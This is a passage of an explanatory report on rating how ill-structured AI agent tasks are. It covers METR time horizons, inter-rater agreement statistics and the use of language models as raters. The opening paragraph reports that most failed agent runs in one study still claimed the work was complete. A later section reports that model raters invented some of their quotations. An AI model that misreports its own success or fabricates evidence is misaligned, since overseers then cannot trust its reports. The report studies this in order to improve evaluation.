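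Unreliable agents do worse when feedback is poor, because they often don't detect their own failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs, about three-quarters, still ended with a message that the work was complete. In the same study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on two open research problems. It did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress and experts rejected both. A false report of success is easy to catch with a test suite, but on an open research problem it may take an expert reviewer to notice.

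### Does messiness slow progress or only delay it?

METR reports that agents improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones. This is its main reply to critics of time horizons, who often argue that agents' progress on clean tasks is weak evidence about real work. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves of the collection. Success rates on the messier half were lower throughout, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau.

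A constant penalty for messiness has a modest effect on forecasts. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, horizons start at o1's 39 minutes and double every 218 days, so models reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If horizons on real work were only half as long, that date would come one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would come 4.8 years later. By the rough conversion between messiness and task length, a five-point increase in messiness over METR's tasks would delay the date by less than two years, provided the penalty stays constant.

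The evidence that the gap between messier and less messy tasks stays the same is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The "messier" half is messy only by the standards of METR's own collection, so its results can't rule out a plateau on tasks with messiness scores of 10 or 12. Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect unequal progress, since raising a success rate from 50% to 90% takes a bigger improvement than raising it from 30% to 70%. The METR note stands by the long-run trend but concedes that the data are insufficient for some secondary and subset analyses. It also explains why better tasks are hard to make. Anything a program can grade can become training material, so tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training environments.

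OpenAI's figures give some support to METR's reply. The rough curve that gives a horizon of a little over two hours in October gives about 50 minutes in March, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. That is at least as fast as the seven-month doubling Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and it comes from real work. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The true improvement was faster if they handed over messier tasks as the agents got better, and slower if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

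## Do people agree when they rate how structured a task is?

Evaluators who use messiness ratings to explain why agents fail assume that the ratings describe the task rather than the rater. If a second rater would have given quite different scores, it is hard to interpret the link between messiness and success, or any claim about how messy a benchmark is. The few studies that have measured agreement on such ratings found levels ranging from close agreement to little better than chance. METR does not appear to have published an agreement figure for its messiness labels.

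### Why 94% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of tasks to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters check 100 tasks for a rare factor, such as an opponent that exploits the agent's mistakes:

| | Second rater: present | Second rater: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: present | 2 | 3 |
| First rater: absent | 3 | 92 |

The two raters agreed on whether a task had an opponent in 94 of 100 tasks, but in 92 of those, neither saw one. At least one rater saw an opponent in the other eight tasks, and both did in only two.

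Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each rater marks the factor on 5% of the tasks. If they picked those tasks at random, both would mark the factor on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of tasks and both would leave it unmarked on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

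$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the factor had been common, with both raters marking it on 47 tasks and neither marking it on another 47, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

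Kappa is lower when a factor is rare, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose two raters each label 95% of tasks correctly, whether or not the factor is present, and make their mistakes independently. If half the tasks have the factor, kappa is 0.81, but if only 5% have it, kappa is 0.45. The lower figure may seem unfair to the raters, but it is a useful warning, because when the factor is that rare, half of the tasks a rater marks as having it don't.

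Kappa is also imprecise for rare factors. In the example with 100 tasks, a rough 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.86. If the second rater had marked one more of the tasks that the first rater marked, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. An evaluator should therefore publish the four counts with kappa.

### Choosing a statistic

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches agreement statistics to the way raters did their work. For ratings of tasks, the main cases are these:

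| Rating design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two raters give every task a yes-or-no label | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters label each task, always the same number of them | Fleiss' kappa |
| Raters use an ordered scale such as 0 to 3, or some ratings are missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two raters give every task a number, and the exact value matters | Intraclass correlation |

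Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that would occur if someone shuffled all the ratings among the tasks:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Unlike plain kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a clarity scale from 0 to 3, two raters who give a task 1 and 2 nearly agree, while two who give it 0 and 3 disagree as much as the scale allows. Plain kappa counts both pairs as equal disagreements. The version of alpha for numerical scales counts a gap of three points nine times as much as a gap of one.

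The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The rater term covers one person scoring every task higher than another does, and the error term covers everything else. Suppose one rater gives four tasks messiness scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 3, 5, 7 and 9. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.77 because the second rater is always two points higher. This shift isn't a problem in a regression if both people rated every task, but if they split the tasks between them, a task's score depends partly on who rated it.

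Caban considers it a serious error to use Cohen's kappa with a changing group of raters. In practice, though, whether you correct for chance often matters more than which correction you use. For the rare factor above, percent agreement is 94%, while kappa and alpha both round to 0.37.

There is no natural cut-off for good agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised drawing firm conclusions only when it is at least 0.8, and tentative ones down to 0.667. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a more lenient scale, on which anything above 0.41 is "moderate" and anything above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban points out that they had behavioural research in mind and that their scale has no special authority in AI evaluation. How much agreement an evaluator needs also depends on how the ratings will be used. Ratings that are too noisy to sort individual tasks may still show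 that one suite of 500 tasks is messier than another, if the same people rated both.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging helps because raters' mistakes partly cancel out. Call the reliability of a single rating $r$, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between tasks. The remaining share, $1 - r$, is error, and averaging $k$ raters divides the error by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

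$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as more raters are averaged. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of nine reaches 0.9. Most of the benefit comes from the first few raters.

Averaging can require too many raters to be practical. Alpha for developers' ratings of how clear SWE-bench issues are was about 0.24. If we treat that as the reliability of one developer's ratings, the formula gives a reliability of only 0.49 for the average of three, and reaching 0.8 would take 13 developers per issue. Improving the rating question would probably take less work than adding that many developers.

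The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their mistakes are independent. If all three misread a vague definition in the same way, averaging their ratings won't remove the mistake. The formula also applies only to averages, so it doesn't cover a rule like OpenAI's, which kept the most severe of three ratings.

### How unreliable ratings weaken a correlation

Noise in the ratings makes messiness look less closely related to success than it really is. In the simplest model,

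$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = R^2_{\text{true}} \times \rho_M \times \rho_E$$

where $\rho_M$ is the reliability of the messiness scores and $\rho_E$ is the reliability of the excess success rates. METR's regression had an R² of 0.251. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that the scores had a reliability of 0.6 and that METR measured excess success perfectly. Then the true R² would be 0.251 / 0.6 ≈ 0.42. The slope would also be steeper. Each extra point of true messiness would go with a fall of about 13.5 percentage points in success, instead of 8.1.

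This correction assumes that the relationship is linear, that the scores used in the regression have a reliability of 0.6 on those same tasks, and that the raters' errors are unrelated to how agents performed. The last assumption could easily be wrong, because METR's raters worked inside the organisation and may have known which tasks agents failed. A rater who remembers repeated failures on a task may be quicker to call it novel or its scoring unclear. Such errors would strengthen the correlation, and the true R² could be below 0.251.

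The same model gives a minimum for the reliability of METR's scores. Random noise can't predict anything, so the observed R² can't be higher than the reliability. Apart from sampling error, the reliability must have been at least 0.25.

Unreliable labels could also explain some null results. If a factor's true correlation with excess success is 0.3 and its labels have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.19, which falls just short of statistical significance with around a hundred tasks. The 2026 analysis that tested about 25 factors one at a time may have missed real effects for this reason.

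The corrected figure is useful for judging how much messiness matters in principle, but not for predicting an agent's success from the available ratings, because those ratings still contain the noise.

### Ratings of human work

Researchers who study jobs have rated work for much longer than AI evaluators have. The largest current effort is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It gets most of its ratings by sending questionnaires to a sample of workers in each occupation and averaging their answers (Handel, 2016, *The O*NET content model*).

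Its item "structured versus unstructured work" measures the worker's autonomy rather than how structured each task is. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context*, which has an item of the same name, defines it as how far the job is structured for the worker, as opposed to letting the worker decide on tasks, priorities and goals. By this definition, a junior analyst whose manager dictates every assignment has a highly structured job, even if today's assignment is "find out why customers are unhappy". A professional chess player has an unstructured job because the player chooses which tournaments to enter and what to study, even though every game has an exact winning condition.

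O*NET's *Work Context* data file gives the average rating for each occupation with its sample size, standard error and confidence bounds. These show how precise the average is, which can be high even when individual workers disagree. Handel estimates that each item has roughly 39 respondents per occupation on average. If occupations' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale and a typical standard error of 0.15, the reliability of the averages would be $1 - 0.15^2/0.5^2 = 0.91$. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single worker's answer would then be only about 0.21. An agent benchmark with one or two raters per task is much closer to the single-worker case.

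Handel also criticises O*NET for treating all variation within an occupation as measurement error. Two accountants may give different answers because one works alone and the other under close supervision, and both may be right. O*NET's *Work Context Questionnaire* for occupation experts has the same problem, because it asks them to consider the different conditions that workers in the occupation experience before answering. Raters of an agent task all see the same task, so their disagreements are more likely to be errors, unless they have different solvers in mind.

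A second tradition starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of task analysability, which is whether people have a known way to handle the problems that come up in their work. Withey, Daft and Cooper developed questionnaire scales for it in 1983, with items such as how far there is a clearly known way to do the work. Analysability is close to Newell's definition of structure, but it differs from having a clear goal. Proving an open conjecture has an exact goal but usually no known routine method. A company may have a fixed procedure for annual performance reviews even if no one can say what the reviews should achieve.

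Published reliability figures for questionnaires of this kind often measure internal consistency, which is whether a person answers related questions in a consistent way. They don't show whether two people agree. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 39 participants judged tasks for a benchmark of AI in language teaching, along with the criteria for scoring answers. Internal consistency was good, but agreement between participants was poor throughout. The tasks still had an average authenticity rating of 4.23 out of 5, so a high average can hide disagreement about individual tasks. Agreement may have been poor partly because the tasks were too similar. If nearly every task deserves a 4 or a 5, small differences between raters can outweigh the differences between tasks.

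Dierdorff and Wilson's 2003 meta-analysis of job-analysis reliability is the broadest evidence on how consistently people rate jobs. They found that raters agreed more about specific tasks than about broad work activities, and that the people doing the jobs gave the least reliable ratings. Most of the ratings concerned qualities such as a task's frequency or importance, which a person can judge without knowing whether the task has a clear goal. People rating structure would probably also agree more when asked specific questions, but their ratings may be more or less reliable than those in the meta-analysis.

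### What is known about ratings of agent tasks

Kwa and colleagues give no agreement statistic in their account of the messiness labels. They don't say whether all three raters labelled every task or divided the tasks up, or how the raters settled disagreements. METR has released its analysis code and raw data, but outsiders can calculate agreement only if the data include each rater's own labels, not just the final ones.

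METR measured agreement elsewhere in the same study, when contractors and maintainers scored finished code. The missing figure for messiness is therefore probably an oversight, or a result of messiness being a minor part of the paper. The omission matters more now that people cite the 8.1-point effect as evidence about real work.

If METR publishes how often its raters agreed, the raw percentage could be misleading because raters can often agree by chance. METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 factors out of 16, so the average factor was present in about a fifth of them. Two raters who marked factors at random at that rate would agree on at least 68% of the labels. Even 80% agreement would therefore mean a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of less than 0.4.

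Agreement on the total score would also be weak evidence that raters agree about the individual factors. In the slow search-page job, on the live site or a private copy, five factors were clearly present and six depended on guesses. If two raters each guessed that three of the six were present, both would give a score of 8. But if they chose entirely different factors, they would disagree about six of the sixteen labels.

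The most encouraging result comes from WebArena Verified, a corrected version of a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of websites. For each of four sites, one main annotator labelled the tasks, and a second person relabelled all of them without seeing the first labels. The labels included whether a task's wording was ambiguous and whether its category was valid. Caban reports an overall kappa of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.85.

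WebArena's 0.83 is far better than the 0.24 for SWE-bench issues. WebArena's annotators gave yes-or-no labels, while OpenAI's developers chose between four levels of clarity. Each WebArena annotator also worked on particular sites and could get to know them. Either difference might explain the gap. The tasks themselves might too, since a request to a shopping site is usually simpler than a bug report. The 0.83 also averages several kinds of label, so agreement about ambiguity alone may have been lower.

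### A survey of 55 papers

AI evaluation papers often don't report how much their raters agree. Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly about evaluating agents or using AI models as judges. For each paper, Caban recorded which agreement statistic it reports, the number of raters, the type of scale, and whether the statistic suits that design.

| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
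| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| A chance-corrected statistic that doesn't suit the design | 11 |
| Percent agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable statistic, but without a threshold or a reason for using it | 2 |
| A suitable statistic with a threshold and a reason | 11 |

Caban describes the 26 papers in the first row of the table as those with no chance-corrected statistic. Another five report only percent agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, so the total is 31, or 56%.

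Caban classified the papers alone and then checked the results with three language models from different companies. Each model read all 55 papers in full and classified them five times. The four raters agreed well about which statistic a paper reports (alpha 0.83) but much less about whether the statistic suits the design (0.54). Caban's finding that 80% of the papers fall short therefore depends heavily on the rater, and the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. The models also had to quote the passage that supported each answer, and 8% to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper.

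The survey can't show how common these problems are across the field. Caban chose papers from nine categories, some of which were meant to contain failures, and five of the papers involved no rating. Several of the 26 papers with no statistic, including the original SWE-bench paper, describe benchmarks that a program scores. When a program applies a fixed rule, there is no second rater, and Caban accepts that agreement is then undefined. Counting the missing statistic as a gap in the scoring seems harsh, but people still decided that the tasks were clear and the tests were fair, and a second person could have checked those decisions.

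The same four raters, reading the same papers, agreed much more when the answer was printed on the page (0.83) than when they had to make a judgment (0.54). This may be the most useful result for someone designing a rating form. By analogy, raters should agree more about whether a task includes a script that reports the score than about whether a competent engineer would be unsure what to do.

### How to raise agreement

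Good definitions settle borderline cases in advance. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, the 2026 factor analysis, has a factor for whether the agent has a tool that reports its exact score. The answer is defined as no if the agent knows the scoring rule but has to calculate the score itself, or if the tool calculates the score but doesn't show it. Another factor, about whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, depends partly on whether the details are "somewhat tricky", which two careful raters could easily judge differently.

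Anchored examples help when a definition can't avoid vague words. An evaluator attaches a real task to each point on the scale, and raters decide which one the new task most resembles. For success criteria, the apostrophe bug with its twelve tests could mark the top of the scale and "make it better" the bottom. A page that has to load in under two seconds "without annoying customers" would fall in between. Natural units can also help. Handel praises O*NET's education and training questions, which use degrees and lengths of time, but finds many of its other items vague. Similarly, "How many times can the agent check its score?" is less vague than "how good is the feedback?" because the answer is a count.

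Using fewer rating levels may also help raters agree. Edgell and colleagues chose pass-or-fail scoring criteria for their benchmark because people find it hard to apply fine distinctions consistently. But a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a slightly vague request from a hopelessly vague one. An evaluator could keep some of that detail by asking several narrow yes-or-no questions about clarity instead of one.

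In training, raters usually label some practice tasks, compare their answers with agreed ones, discuss the differences and then rate new tasks alone. Only the new tasks should count towards the published agreement. There is little direct evidence that training improves agreement on ratings of structure. Agreement stayed low in the later trial of the SWE-bench clarity scale despite weekly meetings, and discussion alone didn't raise it in TASTE. Discussion may help only when it leads to a clearer written rule.

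Raters also need to see what the solver will see. The researcher behind the 2026 factor analysis tried to check some ratings by hand, but some factors were too vague and the researcher didn't always understand the tasks well enough to judge. Opening the files and running the supplied scripts would answer many questions that raters otherwise have to guess at, such as whether a test exists and whether the agent can undo its actions. Familiarity can also save time. METR's maintainers scored finished code more consistently than contractors did, and averaged 3.5 minutes per run while contractors averaged 8.

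The same researcher suggests that a reference solution might help a rater judge how much new thinking a task requires. But a rater who has seen the answer may not notice that the request can be read in two ways. It would be safer for raters to judge clarity first, using only the materials given to the solver, and then read the solution to judge novelty.

### What agreement cannot show

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Even if every worker in an occupation gave the same answer to O*NET's item on structured work, the item would measure the workers' autonomy, not how structured their tasks are. Raters, like graders, can also agree because they share habits, and call a request clear when an outsider would find it vague.

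Efforts to raise agreement can make a rating less valid. An evaluator could get almost perfect agreement about clarity by asking whether the request contains a number, but "make the page 100% better" contains one and is still unclear. To check validity, the evaluator has to compare the ratings with something other than more ratings. One option is to give the request to several competent engineers and ask each to write down, before starting, what they would deliver and how they would know it was finished. If raters call the task clear but the engineers describe different products, the raters are wrong, even if they all agree.

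## Can a language model do the rating?

Getting reliable averages on the SWE-bench clarity scale would take about 13 developers per issue. A language model can rate thousands of tasks for much less, and several recent studies use one as the rater. A careful version of the procedure has five steps:

1. Write a rubric that defines each level of each scale and gives example tasks for it.
2. Give the model the rubric and the task. It can either read the instructions or work inside the task's software environment, where it can open files and run scripts.
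3. Ask for a rating with reasons, including quotes from the task.
4. Have people rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings, and compare the two.
5. Fix any unclear definitions, repeat the comparison on new tasks, and then rate the whole collection.

For the slow search page, a model might rate the success criteria at the lowest level and quote "make it better". A program can check that the quoted words appear in the request. This is worth doing because up to a tenth of the models' quotes in Caban's survey were not in the papers. An invented quote is a good reason to discard the rating, though a genuine one doesn't prove that the rating is right.

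### The ADeLe scales

The largest test of this procedure is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It rates how much test questions demand of the solver on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two record how unusual the question is and how long a competent person takes to answer it.

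Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions at every level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must work out where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels don't depend on which AI systems take the test, so the ratings stay the same when a new model appears.

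GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers over several rounds. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good on this measure, called $r_{WG}$:

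$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of one item's ratings, and $\sigma^2_{\text{random}}$ is the variance if raters chose every level equally often, about 2.92 on a six-level scale.

Like percent agreement, $r_{WG}$ can be high just because most items deserve the same rating. Suppose two raters both give 0 to 45 of 50 questions, and on each of the other five, one gives 2 and the other gives 0. Their $r_{WG}$ is about 0.93, even though they never agree that a question makes any demand. Their Krippendorff's alpha is slightly below zero. Some of the ADeLe scales are lopsided in this way. For spatial reasoning, GPT-4o and the consensus both gave 0 to 29 of the 50 questions checked. So the 0.86 can't be compared directly with the alpha of 0.24 for the SWE-bench clarity ratings.

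A stronger test is whether the ratings predict which questions a language model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to make this prediction for each of 15 language models. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a question the language model got right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The table compares the ADeLe ratings, combined with a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, with two alternatives.

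| Basis for the prediction | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One GPT-4o rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row comes from the supplement to the 2026 version of the paper, in which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested several simpler schemes. The detailed ratings clearly contain useful information, but their lead over a single question about difficulty falls from 0.11 to 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

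Four ADeLe scales come close to measuring ill-structure. One covers identifying relevant information, which matters when the starting information is scattered. Another covers knowing the limits of one's knowledge, which a solver needs to notice that something is missing. A third covers understanding other minds, which would help a solver guess what the shop's manager wants. The fourth covers unusual questions and resembles METR's *novel situation* factor. But these scales measure what the solver needs, not what the task leaves open, so a detective puzzle with exactly one provable culprit could score high on all four.

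None of the scales records whether the goal is clear, which actions are allowed, whether judges share a standard, whether feedback arrives in time or whether the environment is stable. The questions have answer keys, so they probably vary little in these respects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks test the skills an agent needs, such as adapting to a changing situation.

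### Raters that explore the task

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extended model ratings to agents, using tasks from four coding benchmarks, and included a scale much closer to ill-structure. For command-line tasks, this scale runs from a very vague goal, where it's unclear what success looks like, to an exact specification with precise success criteria. For tasks about speeding up code, the lowest level is a vague "make it faster". Another scale measures how hard it is to verify that a solution is correct.

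Claude Opus 4.6 rated most of the properties, using each task's instructions, tests and reference solution. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment, using a command line and Python for up to 100 messages, and rated properties such as how widely the necessary changes were spread through the code. Ge and colleagues used 15 of the ratings to predict which agents would succeed on tasks left out of the training data. The AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for predictions based only on each agent's average success rate. But some of the 15 ratings measure difficulty, such as the complexity of the reference solution, so this result doesn't show how much the vagueness scale contributed.

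In a related comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.79 when the rater was given only the instructions and 0.85 when it also used the tests, solution and environment. But a rater that has been given the solution may miss another way to interpret the request, so the setup that best predicts failure may be a poor one for rating clarity.

A rater also has to know which tools the agent will have, because well-specified tools make the available actions clear and leave the agent less to work out. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies demand ratings to jobs but warns that its profiles describe models on their own, not agents with tools and memory.

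The 2026 factor analysis of METR's tasks dealt with this by giving GPT-5.4 the same tools an agent would have. The model first read the instructions and looked for tests, data and scoring scripts. For each factor, it gave a rating, a confidence score from 1 to 10, a short explanation with evidence, and anything that made it unsure. It was also prompted to check its draft ratings against the definitions and report any definitions it found ambiguous.

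GPT-5.4 rated the tasks without reference solutions, which works better for rating clarity than for rating novelty. The researcher had refined the factors and the prompt on a small set of tasks and found the ratings reasonable in spot checks, but the checks were too limited to be strong evidence. The confidence scores are useful only if low-confidence ratings are wrong more often, and testing that would require careful human ratings of the same tasks.

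The prompt was also flawed because it had GPT-5.4 rate, in the same run as its other ratings, how much harder the task was for AI systems than for people. A model that rates a task as hard for AI may adjust the others to fit. An evaluator can avoid this by asking about difficulty in a separate run.

### Three kinds of consistency

An evaluator needs to check separately whether a model repeats its own ratings, whether it agrees with other models, and whether it agrees with people, because one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the next.

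The easiest check is to run the same model several times, but as with human raters, averaging reduces only random variation. Suppose a model rates tasks with hidden criteria one level too clear on average, with a random standard deviation of 0.8 levels. Averaging 20 runs reduces the random part to about 0.18 levels, but the result is still about one level too clear. If the evaluator uses settings that make the model give the same output every time, its ratings will be perfectly stable whether or not they are accurate.

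A model can be consistent in its own ratings and still disagree with other models. *Learning to Judge* (2026) had models write their own criteria and use them to score text. It describes their judgments as consistent within models but fragmented across them. The study concerned the quality of text, not the structure of tasks, but models could easily differ in the same way over a word like "vague".

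Changing the rater can also affect results on one benchmark but not another. When Ge and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 for most of the ratings, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 on three benchmarks. On the fourth, which tests speeding up code, it fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Even where the AUROC hardly changed, the models may have given different ratings that predicted equally well, so an evaluator should compare the ratings directly.

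A natural target for a model's agreement with people is the level at which people agree with each other. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) used this target to test ratings of how well people handled conflict and managed projects in conversations with AI teammates. Two experts rated the same conversations, and their kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 even after several rounds of practice. Google's Gemini model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

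In the study, Gemini rated conversations, so the result can't show that it would rate the structure of tasks equally well. The result also depends on a formula that Globerson and colleagues trained on the experts' scores. Gemini rated each of the participant's turns 20 times, and the formula converted these ratings into a score for the whole conversation. The formula could correct for ratings that were consistently too generous, so Gemini's uncorrected ratings might agree less well with the experts' scores.

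A bad rubric also makes it easier for a model to match the level of agreement between human raters. On the SWE-bench clarity scale, a model could do this while agreeing only weakly with the developers. A better test is to have several people settle each rating after careful study, then check whether the model comes closer to those ratings than a single new human rater does.

### When the rater misses what the agent misses

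The most serious risk is that the rater and the agent overlook the same ambiguity. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 40 of which are ambiguous. The agent notices the ambiguity in 20 of them and asks about it. It succeeds on 60% of those 20 and on 60% of the clear tasks, but on only 20% of the tasks where it misses the ambiguity. The apparent effect of ambiguity then depends on which tasks the rater catches:

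| Ambiguous tasks that the rater notices | Success on tasks rated ambiguous | Success on tasks rated clear |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 of them, at random | 40% | 55% |
| The same 20 as the agent | 60% | 50% |

If the rater misses ambiguous tasks at random, the effect of ambiguity looks slightly smaller than it is. If the rater misses the same ambiguities as the agent, ambiguity seems to improve performance, because the tasks where it hurt performance are all labelled clear.

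Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's mistakes as a rater were related to its mistakes as a solver. For each of 18 scales, they calculated the correlation between its disagreement with the human consensus and its failure on the question. The average correlation was −0.06, and they concluded that the two were mostly unrelated. But the correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, and five of the 18 were at least 0.29 in either direction. With 50 questions per scale, chance would usually produce about one that large. Positive and negative correlations may have cancelled out in the average.

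Their results are more reassuring about whether a model overlooks demands. GPT-4o never rated a question two or more levels below the consensus on the scale where that question was most demanding. Its large errors were overestimates. For example, it gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for knowledge of applied science, while the consensus was 0, presumably because people counted the question as natural science. But a model may still overlook a second possible meaning of a request, which is harder to notice than a demand for knowledge.

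*Synthetic TLX* (2026) used AI agents to estimate how much mental effort tasks would take people, and found signs of this problem. In an email task, the agents mentioned having to ignore irrelevant data but not the larger number of separate actions. The paper suggests that the agents may have underestimated people's workload because they overlooked such sources of complexity.

Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has an error variance of

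$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five raters with independent errors leaves 20% of a single rater's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains, and adding more raters can't reduce it below 50%. Caban recommends a panel of models from different families, because models from one provider can share biases. This should lower the correlation but probably won't remove it, since different companies train their models on much of the same text. Choosing raters from a different family than the agents also makes sense. In the factor analysis of METR's tasks, the rater and two of the four models came from OpenAI.

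To measure the blind spot directly, an evaluator needs ambiguities that people found without a model's help. The flawed SWE-bench issues are a possible source, if the rater hasn't seen the published reviews. Differences between several agents' results can also reveal a second way to read the task. Identical results are less informative, because all the agents may have made the same wrong assumption.

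### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to the rating prompt can also matter. The single difficulty rating in the ADeLe comparison came from simply asking GPT-4o how difficult each item was. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that question with a written rubric for overall difficulty, the AUROC on similar questions fell from 0.73 to 0.70. A detailed rubric therefore doesn't always work better than a plain question, though it may be easier for people to check.

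Background information in the prompt can influence a rater too. Ge and colleagues described SWE-bench Pro tasks in their prompt as more challenging than those in the standard SWE-bench, and their prompt for the command-line tasks included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard. Including this information is reasonable for predicting difficulty, but a model rating clarity might call a task vague just because the prompt describes it as hard.

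To test whether the rating is sensitive to a task's wording, an evaluator can make two edited versions of each task. One rephrases the request without changing its meaning, such as changing "searches containing an apostrophe return nothing" to "the shop finds no products when a search includes an apostrophe". The other keeps the wording but removes a detail that affects what counts as success. The clarity rating should stay the same for the first version and fall for the second. If it changes by half a level for both, the evaluator can't interpret a half-level difference between two unedited tasks as a difference in clarity.

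## Should the ratings be added into one score?

An evaluator who rates a task on six dimensions (starting information, goal, permitted actions, success criteria, feedback and stability) can publish the ratings as a profile or add them into a total, as METR did with its 16 messiness factors. The choice depends on whether the total is meant to measure a single property that shows up in all six ratings or just summarise six different facts about the task.

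### Reflective and formative measurement

A personality questionnaire might ask people whether they enjoy parties, talk to strangers and get bored when alone. Psychologists assume that one trait, extraversion, influences all three answers. This is reflective measurement, because the answers reflect the trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the model for a single question as

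$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to question $i$, $\xi$ is the person's true extraversion, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly extraversion affects that answer, $\alpha_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If the model is right, the answers should correlate, because they have a common cause. One good question can also replace another without much loss.

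Socioeconomic status works the other way round, as Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer (2001), in *Index Construction with Formative Indicators*, explain. People have high status because they are rich or well educated, and they don't become rich because they have high status. A pay rise raises someone's status without giving them a degree. This is formative measurement, because the items form the index:

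$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_n x_n + \zeta$$

The index is $\eta$, each $\gamma_i$ is the weight of item $x_i$, and $\zeta$ is whatever the items leave out. The items don't have to correlate, but dropping one removes part of what the index measures. An evaluator who simply adds the ratings assumes that every weight is 1 and that $\zeta$ is 0.

Task structure fits the formative model much better. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) recommends checking the direction of causation, whether the items are interchangeable, and whether they vary together. If the shop's manager adds a two-second target to the request about the slow search page, the task becomes better structured because its success criteria are clearer. No hidden quantity of structure rises first and then improves the criteria. The items also aren't interchangeable,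 since a rating of feedback can't replace a rating of permitted actions.

The dimensions may still correlate, because a hasty request tends to have several gaps at once. But the model remains formative, because haste causes the gaps and the gaps make the task ill structured. An evaluator therefore shouldn't remove the feedback dimension from the rating form just because it correlates poorly with the other five.

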